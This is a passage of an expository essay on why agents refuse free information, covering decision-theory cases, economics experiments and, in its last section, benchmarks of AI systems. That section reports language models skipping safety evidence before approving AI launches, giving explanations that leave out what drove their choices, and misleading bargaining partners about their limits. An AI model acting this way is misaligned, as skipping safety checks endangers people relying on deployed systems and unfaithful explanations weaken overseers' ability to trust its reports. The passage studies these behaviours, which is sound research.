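The example also shows that managing the news differs from taking one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent following functional decision theory considers what would happen if their whole decision procedure gave a different answer, including wherever a predictor has run or modelled it. The theory recommends taking one box because a different procedure would have led to a different prediction. But nothing about John's procedure affects the coin, so functional decision theory, like causal decision theory, recommends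 that he keep his dollar. A critic can therefore reject evidential decision theory's recommendation for John without settling Newcomb's problem.

### Credences after memory loss

The calculation for John depends on a disputed question about how people should form beliefs when they don't know what time it is. The Relevance Limiting Thesis, which the philosopher Michael Titelbaum named, holds that learning only about one's own position in time shouldn't change one's beliefs about what the world is like.

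On this view, John learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once. Paying can't change the probability of that, because he can rig the light only after he has seen red. Whether prisoners pay or not, 99% of those facing torture and 19% of the others see at least one red light. John's probability of torture is therefore 0.495/0.59, or about 84%, in both cases. He has no reason to pay, and the objection to evidential theory no longer applies.

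Isaacs and Levinstein say that most philosophers reject the thesis, partly because of cases like this one. Suppose the captors replace each green light with the sequence green, green, red, and each red light with green, red, red. Every prisoner is now sure to see both colours, so according to the thesis he learns nothing from a flash, even though red flashes are more common after tails.

They also change the example so that it doesn't matter who is right. A second fair coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John never has the same experience twice, so seeing a dim red light tells him a plain fact about the world, that he sees a dim red light at some point. On all the main views about such beliefs, his probability of torture is then 90% if he doesn't pay and 86.7% if he does. For readers who think memory loss is itself a failure of rationality, they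 suggest replacing John's two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike.

### Requiring decisions to survive being made

Some evidentialists have tried to avoid results like these by also requiring that an act be ratifiable. An act is ratifiable if, supposing that one has decided on it, no alternative has a higher causal expected value. Not paying passes this test in John's case, but paying fails it, because if he supposes that he has decided to pay, keeping the dollar would leave his chance of torture unchanged.

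The requirement also changes Newcomb's problem. Taking one box isn't ratifiable, because a woman who supposes she will take one box can see that taking both would get her $1,000 more. If she accepts the requirement, she will take both boxes whether or not she looks, so she gains nothing by paying not to look. The requirement therefore removes the aversion to information, but it also rules out taking one box, which most evidentialists want to defend.

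Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of the requirement because it sometimes rules out every option. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz describes an example from Andy Egan. A man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is fairly sure he isn't one, but also fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and he would rather live alongside psychopaths than die. If he supposes he will press the button, he is probably a psychopath, so not pressing looks better. If he supposes he won't, he probably isn't one, so pressing looks better. Neither choice is ratifiable, though not pressing seems clearly wiser.

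Skyrms had raised a different difficulty. To check whether a decision is ratifiable, the agent must recalculate using the news that she is about to make it, which is also a kind of free information. An evidential agent may expect to do worse after recalculating, just as she expects to do worse after looking in the box, so by her own measure she has reason not to recalculate.

### What counts as an ostrich

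Ahmed has also questioned the charge that evidential theory is "ostrich-like". As Isaacs and Levinstein report his view, the term on some meanings applies to every standard decision theory, and on others doesn't apply even to evidential theory. He prefers to reserve it for a theory that recommends changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. Evidential theory doesn't recommend this, because taking the pill is no evidence that things really are wonderful, and the evidential agent cares about what is true rather than how cheerful she will feel.

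This distinction shows that she isn't simply hiding from unpleasant facts. In Optional Newcomb she wants the million dollars, and refusing to look is strong evidence that she will get it. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that evidential theory doesn't recommend the pill, but they don't think much depends on the word. They object that John spends money on something that has only news value.

Ahmed and Huw Price defend taking one box by comparing average returns. They argue that people who take one box get more on average, so causal theorists are committed to an option that everyone can see in advance does worse. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that, by the same reasoning, John should not pay, because payers and non-payers face torture equally often and the payers are also a dollar or two poorer. An evidentialist could reply by counting red lights instead of people, since a smaller share of the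 payers' red lights precede torture. But the payers improve that figure only by producing more red lights, so it is a poor measure of how well they do.

### When causal theory refuses as well

Patrick Maher proved in 1990 that a causal agent can also refuse free information when the act of looking is itself evidence, so refusing doesn't by itself show that someone is an evidential agent. In a variant of Professor Finkelstein's boxes, his predictions are 90% accurate, and he leaves the black-box coin heads up if he expects the subject to look and tails up if he doesn't. A bet on heads wins 50 cents or loses $1. The subject thinks she is as likely to look as not, so she gives heads an even chance and wouldn't bet. If she looks, she will become about 90% sure of heads and will bet, provided that seeing the white-box coin doesn't change her mind. But the causal measure uses her current probabilities,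 by which that bet loses 25 cents on average, so she refuses to look. A ratifiability requirement would allow her to look, because if she supposes that she will, she expects to gain 35 cents. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that, under certain assumptions, the requirement never forbids looking at free evidence.

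## How to tell the reasons for refusal apart

A land buyer who leaves a survey sealed changes what the seller offers, but a Newcomb player who pays not to look in a box doesn't change what is in it, even though the two refusals would look alike to a bystander. Subtracting the causal expected value of refusing from its evidential expected value shows how much of its appeal comes from being evidence of a good outcome that it doesn't cause.

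### Splitting an act's expected value

Subtracting the formula for U(A) from the one for V(A) and rearranging gives

V(A) = U(A) + Σ [c(K | A) − c(K)] V(A and K)

The sum on the right is the evidential term. For each possible set of facts K that the agent can't influence, it multiplies the change that doing A makes to the probability of K by the value of doing A if K is true. The term is zero if doing A gives her no evidence about which K is true. On Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's definitions, V(A) is also the causal expected value of A for someone who supposes that she has already decided on A. The evidential term is therefore the change in an act's causal expected value when she learns that she has chosen it.

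In the card game, K includes the colour of the card and how Ben would respond to what he sees, but not his actual answer, because that depends on whether he has seen Ann look.

A refusal is causally justified if U(not looking) is greater than U(looking). Ann gets 25 if she doesn't look and 1 if she looks in front of Ben. Her choice gives no evidence about the colour or what sort of player Ben is, so the evidential term is zero for both acts. Refusing is therefore better by 24 on both the causal and evidential measures.

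In Optional Newcomb, the predictor is right 99% of the time. Suppose the woman thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, and leave out the $1 fee:

| | Causal expected value (U) | Evidential term | Evidential expected value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to look, then takes one box | 500,000 | +490,000 | 990,000 |
| Looks, then takes both boxes | 501,000 | −490,000 | 11,000 |

Refusing does 1,000 worse than looking causally and 980,000 better evidentially. These differences don't depend on how likely she thinks the box is to be full. For example, if she were already sure that she would refuse, she would think the box 99% likely to be full, so refusing would have an evidential term of zero and looking would have one of −980,000.

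The causal part divides further into the direct and strategic effects, so the value of looking has three parts:

| | Direct effect | Strategic effect | Evidential effect | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with an 80% signal | +20 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| Land buyer | 0 | −35 | 0 | −35 |
| Ann, in front of Ben | +25 | −49 | 0 | −24 |
| Optional Newcomb | +1,000 | 0 | −980,000 | −979,000 |

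### Four tests

An observer usually can't work out these numbers just by watching a person, but he can change one feature of the situation, keep the rest the same, and see whether she still refuses.

Suppose a person knows that nobody else can find out whether she has looked. Others will then treat her the same whether or not she looks, so refusing has no strategic effect. If she refused for the sake of that effect, she should now look. Ann would, because looking doubles her payoff when she is alone with the card. Most of the second movers in the Copenhagen experiment also stopped refusing once their partners couldn't see them do it. The Newcomb player still refuses, because nobody was reacting to her refusal. The test has to hide whether the person looked as well as what she found, because Ann lost even though Ben never saw her card.

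An evidential reason for refusal disappears when a person's choices are no longer correlated with the hidden facts. Suppose the Newcomb player learns that the predictor was ill yesterday and his assistant tossed a coin to decide whether to fill the box. Her choice is now no evidence of what is in it. She will take both boxes whether or not she looks, and she expects $501,000 either way, so she won't pay even $1 to stay ignorant. Similarly, if John, the prisoner who paid to make a warning light uninformative, learns that his captors tossed a coin to decide whether to rig the light, paying gives him no evidence about the red light in front of him, and he keeps his dollar. Ann still has her reason to refuse. Ben's behaviour is correlated with hers only because she causes it, and the test should leave that causal link in place.

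A refusal that ends when the correlation is removed isn't always an evidential one. A causal agent refused to look in Professor Finkelstein's white box because looking would have led her to make a bet that, by her present probabilities, she expected to lose money on. Without the correlation, looking wouldn't lead her to bet, so she would have no reason to refuse. The difference is that evidential agents refuse when looking would be bad news, whereas this causal agent refuses even though looking would be good news. Looking has an evidential term of +60 cents, which outweighs the expected loss on the bet, so an evidential agent would look.

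An insurance reason for refusal disappears if the parties can sign their contracts before the information arrives. Clara and Dan lose nothing from a forecast that comes after they have agreed to pool their harvests. A woman who declines a genetic test only because she fears a higher premium should take it once she holds a policy that the insurer can't cancel or reprice. Offering guaranteed cover first would have shown how many people declined the free BRCA1 test because of insurance.

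This test detects any loss caused by a deal still being open, whether or not the deal is insurance. The land buyer could also have read her survey safely after signing the contract with the warranty. Whether the other side loses too also helps tell the reasons apart. An early forecast leaves both farmers worse off, while the land seller gained 5 when the buyer read the survey.

The fourth change is to fix the agent's later act before she decides whether to look. This removes a self-control reason, because she no longer has a later choice to protect. It also removes the evidential reason in Optional Newcomb. A player who has to take one box expects $990,000 whether or not she looks, so she wouldn't pay a dollar to refuse. John would still pay, because he has no later choice that the light could affect. Fixing the later act therefore separates evidential agents who refuse in order to influence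 their later choice from those who refuse only for the sake of the news.

If the information could be useful, the test should fix a rule for responding to each possible result, because fixing a single act would make the information worthless. The rule should also be private. Suppose Ann has to say "red" whatever she sees. If Ben knows this, he learns nothing from her looking, so he contradicts her whether or not she looks, and her reason for refusing disappears. If he doesn't know, he agrees with her when she has looked and contradicts her when she hasn't. She then expects 0.5 from looking and 25 from refusing, so she still refuses.

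### Restraining a later self

People also refuse information for reasons that come neither from other people's reactions nor from what looking would indicate.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person whose preferences change over time. She is deciding whether to consume something that will affect her later welfare, and she can find out for free by how much. They treat her present and future selves as players in a game who cannot bind one another. In some equilibria she stops learning before she knows everything, and every such equilibrium is better for all her selves than the one in which she learns everything.

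In an invented example, a woman will decide this evening whether to drink. Drinking would give her pleasure worth 4 and cause harm next week worth 6 or 12, with equal probability. In the morning she weighs pleasure and harm equally, so she would rather not drink even if the harm is only 6. In the evening she gives the harm half its weight. Without more information, she counts the expected harm of 9 as 4.5, which is more than 4, and doesn't drink. If she has learned that the harm is 6, she counts it as 3 and drinks, which leaves her 2 worse off by her morning standards. If she has learned that it is 12, she counts it as 6 and doesn't drink. Reading a free leaflet in the morning that reveals the harm therefore leaves her 1 worse off on average.

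Her refusal to read the leaflet is causally justified. Her evening self plays the role Ben had in the card game, but reading the leaflet in secret wouldn't solve the problem, because her evening self would remember what she read. If she could lock up the bottle, she would have no reason to avoid the leaflet.

Ignorance can also help people indulge themselves. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58% of subjects ignored free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal, and the subjects most at risk then ate significantly more. In its model, people with a bias towards the present avoid the information to escape guilt. How much people consume after refusing helps to tell these motives apart. Someone who stays ignorant to restrain herself should consume less than she would have with the information, and someone who wants an excuse should consume more.

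### Keeping an excuse

The best-known experiment on excuses is in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Dana, Weber and Kuang. A "dictator" chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. In one version, A gives a second person $1 and B gives him $5. In the other, his payoffs are swapped, so A is best for both of them. When dictators knew they were playing the first version, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B. When they had to click a button to find out which version they were playing, about half didn't click, and only 37% of those in the first version chose B. The paper concludes that many people who act generously feel compelled to do so and don't much value the fair outcome itself.

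Dictators may have other reasons not to click. Clicking takes effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore replaced the button with two folders, one of which revealed the other person's payoffs. Every dictator had to open one, so refusing took the same time and effort as looking. The procedure also kept the experimenters from knowing who had chosen what.

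| | Kuang and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the fair option when they knew it was fair | 74% | 78% |
| Chose the fair option when they had to find out first | 37% | 22% |

In Larson and Capra's experiment, 53% of dictators chose not to look, and all of them took the $6. The experiment had only 27 dictators, so the exact percentages mean little, but other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues combined the results for 6,531 participants in similar experiments. They found that 40% avoided the information, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points rarer as a result.

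Because the dictators in Larson and Capra's experiment were anonymous, they can't have refused the information to avoid other people's blame. If they wanted an excuse, it was for themselves. Hiding a refusal from everyone else therefore removes the wish to look innocent as a reason to refuse, but not the wish to feel innocent.

Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested how many refusals come from a wish to excuse selfishness and how many have other reasons. In their control condition, the decision-maker makes the same choice with the same information available, but two other people receive the payoffs. She has no selfish act to excuse, so if she still refuses to look, she must have some other reason.

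In four studies with 4,626 subjects, concern about how they appeared to others or to themselves explained at most 19–34% of refusals. Exley and Kessler suggest that the rest may come from laziness, inattention, confusion, reluctance to trade one person's interests against another's, or not wanting to learn that the payoffs one prefers are out of reach. Their estimate is less than half of what the usual method suggests, which compares the share of people who refuse to look with the share who act selfishly when they have to know, and treats the difference as excuse-making. This method misses selfish people who refuse in order to look better. It can also count a generous person as making an excuse when she refused because she wasn't paying attention and then kept the extra dollar.

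### Distrust, dread and cost

In Neth's example, an agent refuses information because she doesn't trust herself to draw the right conclusion from it. She knows that a coin is fair and will be tossed twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. She currently expects to lose 50 cents on average with either bet, so she doesn't bet.

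She can see the result of the first toss for free, which should make no difference. But suppose she thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of thinking that heads makes tails more likely next time. If she commits it after seeing heads, she will become 90% sure of tails and bet on it. Looking therefore costs her ε/2 dollars on average and can't benefit her.

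In Neth's other example, the information is useful because the coin may be biased and she doesn't know which way. If the first toss lands heads, she should think heads two-thirds likely on the second. She can now also choose a small bet that wins or loses $1, or a large one that wins $2 or loses $10. After seeing the first toss, she should make the small bet on the same result, which is worth a third of a dollar on average. If she overreacts and becomes 90% sure, she will make the large bet, which loses $2 on average by her current probabilities. If ε is the chance she assigns to overreacting, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars, so she should refuse if ε is more than one in seven.

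Her refusal is causally justified even if she would never in fact make this mistake. Neth thinks this also explains some ordinary habits, such as marking essays without seeing the students' names or not checking one's investments every day. A binding rule for responding to each result would remove the problem, so she would happily look if she could commit herself to the small bet.

Dread is different, because the person would suffer from knowing the answer whatever she did with it. If she refuses a medical test out of dread, none of the four tests will change her mind. It may help to ask whether she would let her doctor see the result and act on it without telling her. If she would, she values what the information can do but doesn't want to live with knowing it.

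Finally, a person may refuse because looking takes too much time or effort. Neth remarks that nobody thinks a person has to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner. An experiment can remove this reason by making it as much trouble to refuse as to look, as Larson and Capra did with their folders.

### Motives against tests

In this table, "Goes" means that someone with only this reason should stop refusing after the change, and "Stays" means that she should keep refusing.

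| Reason for refusing | Nobody can tell whether she looked | Her choices no longer indicate the hidden facts | Contracts signed first | Her later response privately fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To change what others do (card game) | Goes | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| To keep insurance available (farmers) | Goes | Stays | Goes | Stays |
| To avoid bad news that depends on her later choice (Optional Newcomb) | Stays | Goes | Stays | Goes |
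| To avoid bad news that doesn't (John) | Stays | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| To restrain a later self | Stays | Stays | Stays | Goes |
| Distrust of her own updating | Stays | Stays | Stays | Goes |
| To have an excuse in others' eyes | Goes | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| To have an excuse in her own eyes | Stays | Stays | Stays | Goes |
| Dread | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Cost | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

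Some reasons produce the same pattern, so the observer needs to make a further change to tell them apart. Making the refusal look accidental helps someone who wants an excuse in others' eyes, as the Cologne experiment suggested, but not someone who wants to commit herself. To separate distrust from temptation, the observer can have an adviser work out what the news implies and tell the person the correct odds. This is enough for the bettor who fears the gambler's fallacy, but it doesn't help the woman with the bottle, because in the evening she already understands the odds but cares less about the harm.

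One person can have several of these reasons at once, and a group usually has a mixture. When an experiment removes one reason, the fall in the share who refuse measures how many people would not have refused without it. By this measure, most of the refusers in Copenhagen needed the strategic reason. The tests also depend on what people believe, so telling a subject that nobody can see her choice reveals little if she suspects a camera.

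### When a refusal doesn't reveal the agent's theory

If an evidential agent took Ann's place in the card game, her evidential term would be zero, so she would refuse to look in front of Ben for the same reason as a causal agent. Her refusal would show that she understands the game, but not which theory of choice she follows.

Hiding the look separates the two theories only if Ben can predict her. Suppose Ben knows her well enough to guess correctly, with probability a, whether she looked when she was alone with the card. He contradicts her if he guesses that she didn't look and agrees with her if he guesses that she did. Her evidential expected values are

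V(not looking) = 25a + 0.5(1 − a)

V(looking) = a + 50(1 − a)

Not looking has the higher value if a is above about 67%. A causal agent still looks, because looking doubles her payoff whatever Ben has guessed. An evidential agent playing an old friend may therefore keep refusing in private, which an observer could mistake for dread or habit. Replacing the friend with a stranger who can't predict her should make her look.

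### Refusing before and after a prediction

Suppose the predictor in Optional Newcomb fills the box at noon and watches the woman until then. At eleven o'clock she pays $1 to have the opaque box sealed until she has chosen. She follows evidential theory, so she will take one box if she hasn't looked inside. The predictor sees that she can't look, expects her to take one box, and puts in the million. He is still right 99% of the time, so she expects $990,000 before the fee, instead of $11,000.

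Her refusal helped cause the money to be in the box. At eleven o'clock the contents of the box still depend on what she does, so they aren't part of K. The whole $979,000 gain is causal, and the evidential term is zero.

If she pays the same dollar for the same seal at one o'clock, after the predictor has acted, the refusal now loses $1,000 causally and gains $980,000 evidentially. V favours it by $979,000 at both times, so an evidential agent has no reason to care whether it is before or after noon. That timing is the main thing to find out when judging whether the refusal is causally justified.

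The early refusal helps her only because she takes one box when she is ignorant. A causal agent would take both boxes whether or not she had seen inside, and the predictor would know it, so a seal would not help her. She would have to bind herself to take one box, which she would gladly do before noon.

Some theories recommend doing after noon what one would have wanted to commit to before noon. Isaacs and Levinstein mention cohesive decision theory, which tells people to do whatever they would have wanted to commit to at the beginning of their lives, before anyone had made a prediction. It recommends taking one box because that fits the plan, not because it is good news. Putting someone in John's cell could show whether she follows such a plan or is an evidential agent, who simply wants good news. Committing in advance to pay for the misleading light would not have changed the coin's odds,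 so a person following the plan keeps her dollar, while an evidential agent pays.

A late refusal can also be causally justified if the game will be repeated. Suppose a future predictor will judge the woman by her record. Refusing today costs her $1,001, including the fee, but she recovers that amount in expectation if refusing raises her chance of a full box next time by just over a tenth of a percentage point.

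### Two copies of one agent

Isaacs and Levinstein replaced John's two rounds with twins who were sure to choose alike. When two agents reason the same way, each one's refusal can be evidence that the other refuses too, even if neither can see or affect the other.

Suppose two strangers will play either the conflict game or the common-interest game that illustrated the experiment by Kandel and colleagues, each equally likely. Each player has an adviser that can find out which game it is, and the advisers are copies of one computer program. A player defects if their adviser has found out that it is the conflict game, and otherwise cooperates. Neither player can see what the other knows.

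These are an adviser's expected results for its own player:

| | The other copy refuses | The other copy looks |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 5 | 3 |
| Looks | 5.5 | 4.5 |

A causal agent looks, because looking is better by 0.5 or 1.5, depending on what the other copy does. An evidential agent that is certain both copies will decide alike refuses, because it expects 5 if both refuse and 4.5 if both look. It also refuses whenever it thinks the chance that they will decide alike is more than five in six. If the copies are sure to match, and the agent initially thinks the other copy is equally likely to refuse or look, refusing loses 1 through its causal effects but gains 1.5 as evidence that the other copy refuses, for a net gain of 0.5.

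Whether to call this refusal justified depends on what counts as influence. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that functional decision theory, which evaluates whole decision procedures, uses a formula of the same form as U. The two differ in what counts as K. In functional decision theory, the other copy's choice isn't a fixed fact, because both copies run the same procedure. The theory therefore recommends refusing, and its calculation has no evidential term. Anyone who calls a copy's refusal causal or evidential needs to state which theory they are assuming. The question doesn't arise for Ann, because nobody else in the game runs her procedure.

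The correlation also has to cover the decision to look but not the moves that follow. Suppose two evidential copies played the game themselves. If both learned that they were in the conflict game, each would take its own cooperation as evidence of the other's. Each would then compare the 4 it gets if both cooperate with the 3 it gets if both defect, and cooperate. The copies would therefore cooperate whatever they learned and average 5 with or without the information, so they would have no reason to refuse it.

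An observer can tell evidential and causal reasons for refusal apart by making two changes. Telling an adviser that the other player's adviser runs a different program removes the evidential reason. Letting the players see whether each other's advisers have looked creates a causal, strategic reason, because a refusal could then persuade the other player to cooperate.

### Strategic refusals that nobody sees

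People should have no strategic reason to refuse information when nobody can see them refuse, but about one in ten of the Copenhagen players still did, even though it left them worse off. If they thought that refusing in secret would win them a better offer, their motive was strategic but mistaken. The refusal wasn't causally justified, because U(looking) was higher than U(not looking). A strategic motive therefore doesn't show that a refusal is causally justified.

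The same behaviour can also be sensible when Ann doesn't know whether Ben is watching. If he contradicts her whenever he hasn't seen her look, she should refuse as long as she thinks it more than about 51% likely that he can see her. Refusing is then the right choice given what she knows, even if an observer who knows that Ben left the room thinks she has wasted 25.

Ann may also be following a fixed policy of never looking. Suppose she expects to play Ben 99 more times, and he will contradict her as long as he believes she never looks. A secret look today gains her 25. If he finds out, he will agree with her from then on, and she will get 24 less in each later round, or 2,376 less in all. Looking is worthwhile only if the chance that he finds out is below about 1%. Few people can be that sure of a secret, so never looking may be her best policy, even though Ben will not see most of her refusals.

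Practice and explanation help to tell a mistake from a policy. Someone who refuses by mistake should stop once she sees what she loses by refusing, as some of the Copenhagen players did. Someone with a policy can say who would find out if she broke it, and should make an exception if she gets a guarantee she believes. If she still refuses, strategy doesn't explain her refusal, and the observer should reconsider dread, habit, or evidence about something she can't change.

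## What is known about AI systems that decline to look

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn down information as people can. For example, a model might approve software without opening the safety report. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, measured how often this happens.

Tafveez's benchmark, SAFE, has 900 scenarios. In each, the model plays a professional who must decide whether to launch an AI system, such as an emergency triage assistant or a fraud detector. It can inspect evidence about the system first, or skip it and launch at once. A successful launch earns 100 points, a launch that later fails costs 150, and a cancelled one earns nothing. The scenarios vary the chance that the evidence will reveal a problem, how serious such problems usually are, what it costs to look, and how the evidence is presented.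 Two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI went through each scenario five times. These are their inspection rates in the scenarios that offered a named report directly:

| Model | Overall | Problems usually negligible | Problems usually severe | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
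| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

Severity changed the models' behaviour much more than probability did. Tafveez finds this notable because the models weighed expected costs against benefits in nearly all their explanations, and that comparison should depend on both severity and probability.

Part of the difference follows from the payoffs, though. Suppose a serious problem always makes the launch fail and a minor one never does. If there is a 10% chance of a serious problem, launching without inspecting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 75 points. Inspecting first is worth 90 points before its cost, because the model can cancel a bad launch. Inspecting therefore adds 15 points at a 10% chance, and 105 at 70%. If the problems are minor, it adds nothing at any probability. If half the severity levels count as serious, a model that calculated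 perfectly would inspect about 25 percentage points more often at 70% than at 10%, given SAFE's prices of 0, 10, 30 and 60 points. Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and o3 showed increases of 13 to 21 points, fairly close to that. The prompts don't say how likely a problem is to make a launch fail, so there is no exact standard for judging the models.

Tafveez also took cases where a model had skipped the evidence and changed one feature at a time. When looking became free, the models inspected in 91–100% of these cases. Raising the chance of a problem to 70% changed the decision in only 9% of o3's cases, 19% of GPT-5.5's and 30% of Sonnet 4.6's, but 66% of Opus 4.8's. The models had mostly skipped the evidence when problems were minor, and a higher probability of a minor problem gives little reason to look.

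Once they had looked, all four models halted in 88–100% of cases where the finding called for it. Opus 4.8 looked most often but was less cautious afterwards than Sonnet 4.6, halting after 53% of its inspections compared with 74%.

### A price and a duty

Tafveez ran a second experiment on 50 scenarios to find out why models skip evidence. Looking was either free or cost 60 points. Some versions added a duty to fix any problem found before launch, sometimes with a warning that this might delay or cancel the project.

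| Condition | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Costs 60 points, no duty | 72% | 32% | 33% | 18% |
| Free, with a duty that may cancel the project | 100% | 90% | 100% | 40% |

When looking was free and the models were given the duty without the warning that the project could be cancelled, o3 inspected 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 inspected 96%. Most of the avoidance was therefore a response to the price of looking and the threat to the project, rather than to the duty itself.

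These are ordinary causal reasons. Reading the records takes 60 points, so the information isn't free. On the assumptions above, it is worth that only if the problem is serious and more than 40% likely. The cancellation warning is another reason not to read them. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the records mention a minor fault that would not have hurt the launch. Launching without reading them earns 100 points. If finding the fault means cancelling the project, reading the records earns only 30 on average. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because reading the records can take away the option of launching as planned.

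Adding a duty that might cancel the project sometimes made models inspect more, even though a model trying to avoid responsibility should have inspected less. When looking meant losing 60 points, the duty raised inspection from 33% to 55% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 96% for Opus 4.8. Tafveez suggests that the language of obligation may have made inspection sound like standard procedure.

SAFE can't show whether a model would refuse information for strategic reasons, because the cancellation rule is fixed in advance and no other player sees whether the model has looked and then decides how to treat it. It also can't show whether a model would refuse for evidential reasons, because nobody has predicted the model's choice and nothing else links that choice to the hidden facts.

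Tafveez looked for the kind of excuse-making that Dana, Weber and Kuang found in people. A Google model sorted the explanations by type and never labelled a decision to skip as "strategic ignorance". Tafveez uses the term for any explanation that treats not knowing as useful, which is broader than its meaning in bargaining theory. Two human annotators each agreed with more than 90% of the labels in a sample of 90.

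Still, a model's explanation can leave out what affected its decision. In 25 selected cases per model, Tafveez replaced a vague offer of background records with the possibility of finding a named report. This changed 48–80% of the decisions, depending on the model, but only 20–68% of the explanations mentioned it. So the lack of excuses in the explanations is weak evidence that the models weren't making any.

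The results have other limits. The work is a preprint by a single author, and the points are hypothetical. Tafveez chose some of the 50 scenarios because models had already inspected less in them, so the percentages in the second table don't estimate how often models skip evidence in general. Running one model many times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning many people. Two of the models already have successors. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 (*System Card*, 2026) and Claude Sonnet 5 as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 (*System Card*, 2026).

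### Bargainers who know less

No published experiment seems to have let language models refuse information in front of a bargaining partner. Researchers have instead assigned models different amounts of information, as Siegel and Fouraker did with people in 1960.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), copies of the same model haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a limit, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept, and the gap between the limits was the gain to be shared. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The table gives each side's average share of the gain when it knew the other side's limit and when it didn't. In both cases, the other side knew both limits.

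| Model | Buyer who knows | Buyer who doesn't | Seller who knows | Seller who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 48% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 46% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 50% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 43% | 64% |

All five models did better in both roles when they knew less, though the Qwen buyer's gain is too small to mean much. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had expected the informed side to win more. Informed agents often misled their partners about their own limits, but this didn't get them better prices.

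Their explanation is that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side conceded. Siegel and Fouraker proposed a similar explanation for people. If this is right, an informed bargainer could have ignored what it knew and made the same ambitious offers, so it lost by using its information badly. The experiment can't rule out that opponents also treated an uninformed partner differently, and it covers only single negotiations between copies of one model.

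*Who Should Know What?* (2026) varied how much GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 knew when they bargained. When two copies of one model bargained, 17 of 30 negotiations with full information included a final offer, compared with 5 of 30 with coarser information. The demand rose in 13 of those 17 and 2 of those 5. More information went with tougher behaviour near the deadline, but it also affected which negotiations were still open by then, so the deadline may not explain the difference. Here too, the experimenters decided what each side knew.

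### Reasoning in Newcomb-type problems

Other studies test whether models treat their own choices as evidence of what someone else will do, as an evidential agent does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the conflict game in the last section. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and ran each case ten times.

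Some models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Under these assumptions, cooperating in the conflict game has an expected payoff of 4s, where s is the probability of a match, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3, so cooperating is better when s is above 75%.

Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated by somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and its reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero above that.

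The six models' behaviour looks evidential, but some other results don't fit that reading. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 also cooperated when they were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Merely mentioning similarity may therefore prompt some models to cooperate.

A model can also understand evidential reasoning without following it. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the Decision Theory Benchmark, which tests the two separately. It has 407 questions that test whether a model can reason correctly about cases involving predictors or copies, and 130 questions, with no correct answers, about which choices it favours. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the first set correctly,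 against 40% for random guessing. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding, from its tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tended to view evidential theory more favourably.

An informal post, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, tested models current in early 2026. According to its title, they all took one box in Newcomb's problem but chose to smoke in the case where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Functional decision theory recommends both choices, and so do evidentialists who accept the tickle defence, so we can't tell from the answers which theory a model follows, if any.

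Testing whether a model would pay not to look in the box would reveal more. As in Optional Newcomb, an evidential agent would pay and a causal agent wouldn't. An agent following functional decision theory doesn't need to pay either, because the theory recommends taking one box even after seeing the million.

### An experiment that would separate the reasons

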